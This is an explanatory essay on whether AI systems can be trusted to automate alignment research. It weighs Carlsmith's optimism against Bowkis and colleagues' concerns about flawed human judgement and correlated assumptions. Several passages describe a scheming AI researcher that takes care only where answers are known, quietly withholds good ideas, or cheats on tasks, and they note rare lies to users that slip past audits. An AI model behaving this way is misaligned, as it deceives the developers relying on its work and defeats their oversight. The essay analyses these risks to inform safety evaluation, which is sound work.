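Passing a test is weaker evidence that an AI's research is sound if the AI may be hiding mistakes. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* compares an AI researcher to an employee who writes software. A manager's checks may catch every innocent mistake but miss one the employee is trying to hide. The checks are good enough only if the manager also has reason to believe the employee is honest.

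Scheming would undermine a recovery test most, because the test assumes that a system which does good work on known problems will do similar work on unknown ones. A scheming system could be careful only where it expects someone to know the answer. It could also hold back good ideas, and auditing the ideas it did propose would not reveal this. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate of cheating is weak evidence about a system that is.

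### Whether checking is easier than discovering

Carlsmith, writing in April 2025, was hopeful about automating alignment research if developers can prevent or detect scheming. He starts with three ways people evaluate research. Sometimes they only need to check whether a number went up. In what he calls *normal science*, such as biology or physics, they ask whether an experiment was sound, whether the explanation fits the other data, and what it predicts. In *conceptual research*, such as philosophy, they have to rely mostly on reasoning.

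People have a good record of judging normal science, and in his view much alignment research is normal science. Developers could automate that part first, then use enormous amounts of this automated research to find better ways to evaluate conceptual work and detect scheming.

The automated researchers in this plan need only match the best human experts. Anyone who believes that people could solve alignment unaided already assumes that people can recognise good alignment research. AI systems could also help people evaluate research by breaking a long evaluation into small questions, arguing opposite sides in front of a human judge, or spending far more time on a paper than any referee can.

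When nobody can check a system's work directly, people can look at how the system generalises. Suppose they can mark physics problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, harder level. They could train the system on the first level and test it on the second. A good result would be some evidence that it would also do well on the third, provided it isn't scheming. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to find ways of evaluating work they can't check directly, because they want to automate biology and product design as well.

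Some experience supports him. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing those methods would have. They also noticed the agents' shortcuts, which they had not foreseen.

Carlsmith also sees limits to how well people can evaluate alignment research. Experts disagree about which existing work is good, and when they judge a colleague's paper, they usually know that the colleague was trying to get it right. He also doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even with AI systems debating it for them. Experts might have the same difficulty evaluating superhuman research.

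Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that automated alignment research could go catastrophically wrong even if no system is scheming. They worry about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples are deciding what a benchmark result implies about a future model and combining many results into one estimate of risk. A system trained to please human judges on such tasks will tend to make the mistakes those judges miss.

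Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers won't look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test might see the name. Reviewers may have to rush because agents produce so much research. Eventually, the agents' arguments may use concepts that people can't understand.

Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a new model is as likely as not to be scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds that it is. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. But suppose all ten depend on one assumption about how language models work, which still has a 10% chance of being wrong after everyone has read them. If it is wrong, the papers are worthless and the probability is still 50%. The overall probability is then

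0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%, some fifty times higher. Another hundred papers with the same assumption would not bring it below 5%.

Automated researchers do seem prone to such overlap. In the deception study's companion experiments, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, relied on essentially the same training technique. Wen and colleagues found that agents left to choose their own research directions soon converged on a few. Assigning each agent a different direction prevented this and produced better results. Developers can therefore reduce this kind of overlap, but they can't as easily train each agent differently.

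Bowkis and colleagues accept that other sciences have survived serious errors. Physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 forced them to give it up. Nothing terrible happened in the meantime, but if developers release a dangerous model after wrongly concluding that it is safe, they may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

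The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Carlsmith also expects conceptual research to be hard to evaluate, and Chen and colleagues chose their problems partly because benchmarks could score them instead of fallible human judges. They disagree mainly about how far success on checkable problems will carry over to problems that are harder to check.

Checking seems easier than discovering when the claim is that a method raises a certain score on new data, because anyone can run the method and measure the score. A claim that a model won't deceive its users is harder to check because it covers every situation the model might meet, so a checker has to search for an exception. If a model lies in one conversation in 100,000, an audit of 1,000 conversations has a 99% chance of finding no lies. An audit would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At that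 rate, a system with hundreds of millions of users would produce thousands of such lies.

Developers have good reason to use AI systems to find training methods, and to trust those methods as far as independent tests have checked them. They have much less reason to let the same systems judge whether the accumulated results show that a model is safe to release. Anyone who relies on such a judgement should at least ask which assumptions the results share and how likely each is to be wrong.

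Experiments could narrow the disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring how much AI assistance improves the judgement of people without the relevant expertise, using research tasks that experts can mark reliably. They also suggest planting errors in a collection of papers and counting how many reviewers find with AI help. Optimists and pessimists could each predict the results. High scores would support relying on AI researchers for work that today's best experts can still judge, but the experiments can't include errors that no expert would recognise.
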